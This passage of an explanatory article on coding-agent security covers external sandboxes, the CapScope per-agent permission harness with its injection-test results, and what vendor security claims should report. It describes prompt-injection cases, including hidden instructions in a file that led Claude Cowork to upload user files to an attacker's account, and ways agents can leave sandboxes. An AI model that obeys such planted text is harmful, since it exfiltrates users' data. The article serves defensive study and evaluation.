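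People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because of the software's design rather than security. But a plan shows where the work is heading, which is hard to see from individual commands.

### Sandboxes that leave the agent outside

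In November 2026, Willison and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released software for what they call external sandboxes (Willison, 2026). The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends each piece of code to a server, which runs it inside. The server comes in three versions, and developers can use any of them with Claude Code, Codex or a smaller open-source agent called Pi.

The sandboxes can limit network access to a list of approved addresses, which the user can change while the agent is working. They can also replace a placeholder with a real credential in outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the credential. A hostile package would still run in such a sandbox, but it could read fewer files and send them to fewer addresses.

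Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement for Claude Cowork. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, but any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine, so that Claude could help fix the machine when it broke, but still ran the agent's code inside it. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the code can reach.

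Because the agent runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox covers only the code that the agent sends to it. A harness flaw that starts a program on the developer's own machine would bypass the sandbox. The agent could also bypass it if the developer left the agent's ordinary command tool switched on. The design works well for Willison's main aim of making it safer to try out models that run on a user's own computer, where mistakes and prompt injections could otherwise do damage.

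Even a sandbox that works perfectly leaves some things exposed. The project has to be inside it, so hostile code can read and damage whatever the user has put there. The user may also take the finished work out and run it elsewhere, along with any hostile code in it.

Attackers can also steal data through approved network addresses. Claude Cowork had to be able to contact Anthropic's servers, and outside researchers found that an attacker could exploit this. They placed a malicious file in the user's folder, and its hidden instructions led Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that use any key other than the user's, and now treats each approved address as granting access to everything a program can do there.

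The overall risk also depends on which commands run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside it. Thariq Shihipar told Willison that auto mode can approve a request to leave the sandbox, for example to use the network. This is convenient, but it makes the sandbox's strength depend partly on the classifier. A user who wants a firm limit needs one that the agent can't lift through anything it does.

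Isolation also has drawbacks. Companies that tested Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect the logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. For Claude Code, Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. But the sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84%, so it will save some users work.

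### Permissions the agent can't talk its way around

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to everything inside it. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, introduce a harness called CapScope that gives each agent on a shared task different permissions. In their example, one agent runs tests and another edits the code. If the test output contains a planted request to edit a file, the test-running agent can't comply because only the other agent may edit.

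CapScope sets permission limits before any agent has read the project's contents. A language model receives the user's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks that prediction and turns it into fixed limits for the whole task. When one agent delegates work to another, the new agent can receive only permissions within those limits.

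Each permission, or "capability", is a pair (*k*, *φ*). Here *k* is the type of action (reading, writing or running a command), and *φ* is a test of its details, such as whether a file is in a certain folder. If an agent requests an action of type *k*′ with details *a*, the harness allows it only when the agent holds a capability for which:

*k* = *k*′ and *φ*(*a*) is true

The harness only has to look up whether this agent may take the action it requests. It doesn't have to determine whether a planted sentence prompted the request. The list of capabilities is outside the model's context, so no text can change it.

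The researchers compared CapScope with three simpler policies on five small Python repairs. They planted malicious requests in five places, including the project's README and its test output, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 75 runs per policy.

| Policy | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
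| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Permissions fitted to the task but shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks involved actions that would be normal in another task, such as changing a project file. Fitting the permissions to the task helped somewhat, and dividing them between agents helped much more.

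The model was not especially good at spotting the attacks. Under CapScope, it proposed the malicious action in 34 of 75 runs, and the harness stopped nearly all of those actions. The three attacks that succeeded were all planted in the project's instruction file for agents. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can still influence how the coordinating agent describes a job, and therefore which available permissions the next agent receives.

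CapScope more than doubled the mean time compared with no restrictions, although five runs that hit the 15-minute limit account for part of the increase. The median was 208 seconds. The model often responded to a refusal by trying the malicious action again, which also wasted time. Only two of the seven failed repairs failed because the initial prediction had left out a necessary permission.

These results come from small repairs and a single model, Qwen3.5-Flash. A large change to a project would need permissions that are harder to predict. The attacks were the same for every policy, so nobody tried to adapt one to CapScope's weaknesses. The approach is promising, but 3 in 75 is not yet a good estimate of how it would do against a determined attacker.

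CapScope also does very little about trojan-style code. An agent allowed to run the tests can start any hostile code that the tests load, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary. CapScope doesn't reliably keep files secret either, because its command tool lets agents search outside the folders they are allowed to read. In the risk formula, it could cut *s*₁ sharply and leave *s*₂ almost unchanged.

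### What a security claim should state

A reader can use a success rate in the formula only if the vendor says what the rate measures. The table shows the seven most important details and how Anthropic handled them when it reported the Trajectory Labs result in August 2026.

| What the claim should state | What Anthropic's post stated |
|---|---|
| Kinds of attack covered | Indirect prompt injection |
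| Tools and permissions | Product versions, permission modes and a shared browser integration |
| Whether the attacks were adaptive | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested |
| Number of independent scenarios | 72, with ten runs of each |
| Definition of success | An irreversible action that could harm the user |
| Safeguards switched on | Auto mode, compared with no permission checks; the vendors' own browser safeguards were absent |
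| Kinds of attack not tested | Did not say that the test left out trojan-style code and harness flaws |

The post did well on the first six. The missing one matters because many readers don't know other kinds of attack exist, so they wouldn't notice that the test had left them out.

The "remote code execution" tests that CAISI added to its tests of agent hijacking measured prompt injection, although the name sounds as if it covers trojan-style code. In those tests, a planted instruction told the agent to download and run a hostile program. A vendor could therefore pass them and still have a product that readily runs a software test with hostile code hidden in it.

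CAISI's results also show how much adapting attacks to a model can change their success rate. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used during development. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate, from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The figures and the model are old, but the reasons for reporting the method still apply.

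It also helps to know which model the attackers developed their attacks on. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Every model failed at least once. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If that holds for newer models, attacks developed on a resistant Claude model could still be a hard test for GPT-5.6 Sol, while attacks developed on GPT-5.6 Sol would be an easy test for Claude.

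*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) treats the attacker's model, the number of attempts allowed, the harness and the scenario as part of the measurement. It also found that overall scores hid weaknesses in particular scenarios, which is a good reason to publish results for each scenario. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends judging success from records of changed files and network traffic where possible. These records are particularly useful for hostile code, because the agent may report only that the tests passed.

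A vendor should also report how its defence affects the agent's normal work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations omit how often a defence blocks legitimate work. Its example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of normal behaviour, which few people would keep switched on. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly recommends reporting security and usefulness together, along with delays and the amount of human help needed. Bouras and colleagues reported most of this for CapScope, which makes their results much easier to judge.

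So far, official guidance covers only parts of the list. In January 2026, NIST published a draft on automated benchmarks for language models and agents, with a section on analysing and reporting results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and says that such benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal. A best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agent evaluations.

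In a Federal Register (2026) notice, CAISI asked for evidence about hijacking, backdoors and other attacks on agents, and said the responses might inform technical guidelines. The UK AI Security Institute has helped design and analyse tests, but neither it nor CAISI appears to require vendors to publish a separate rate for each kind of attack.

OWASP has separate entries for hijacked goals, compromised supply chains and unexpected code execution, and gives a real incident as an example of each. These would be a reasonable starting point for separate rates, as long as testers decided beforehand where to count attacks that fit more than one entry. *SoK* recommends a similar approach for developers' own testing, with a core set of tests based on the OWASP and MITRE categories and an automatic failure if the success rate of attacks by any one route rises by more than two percentage points. Under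 that rule, better protection against prompt injection couldn't make up for an increase of that size in successful attacks with hostile code.
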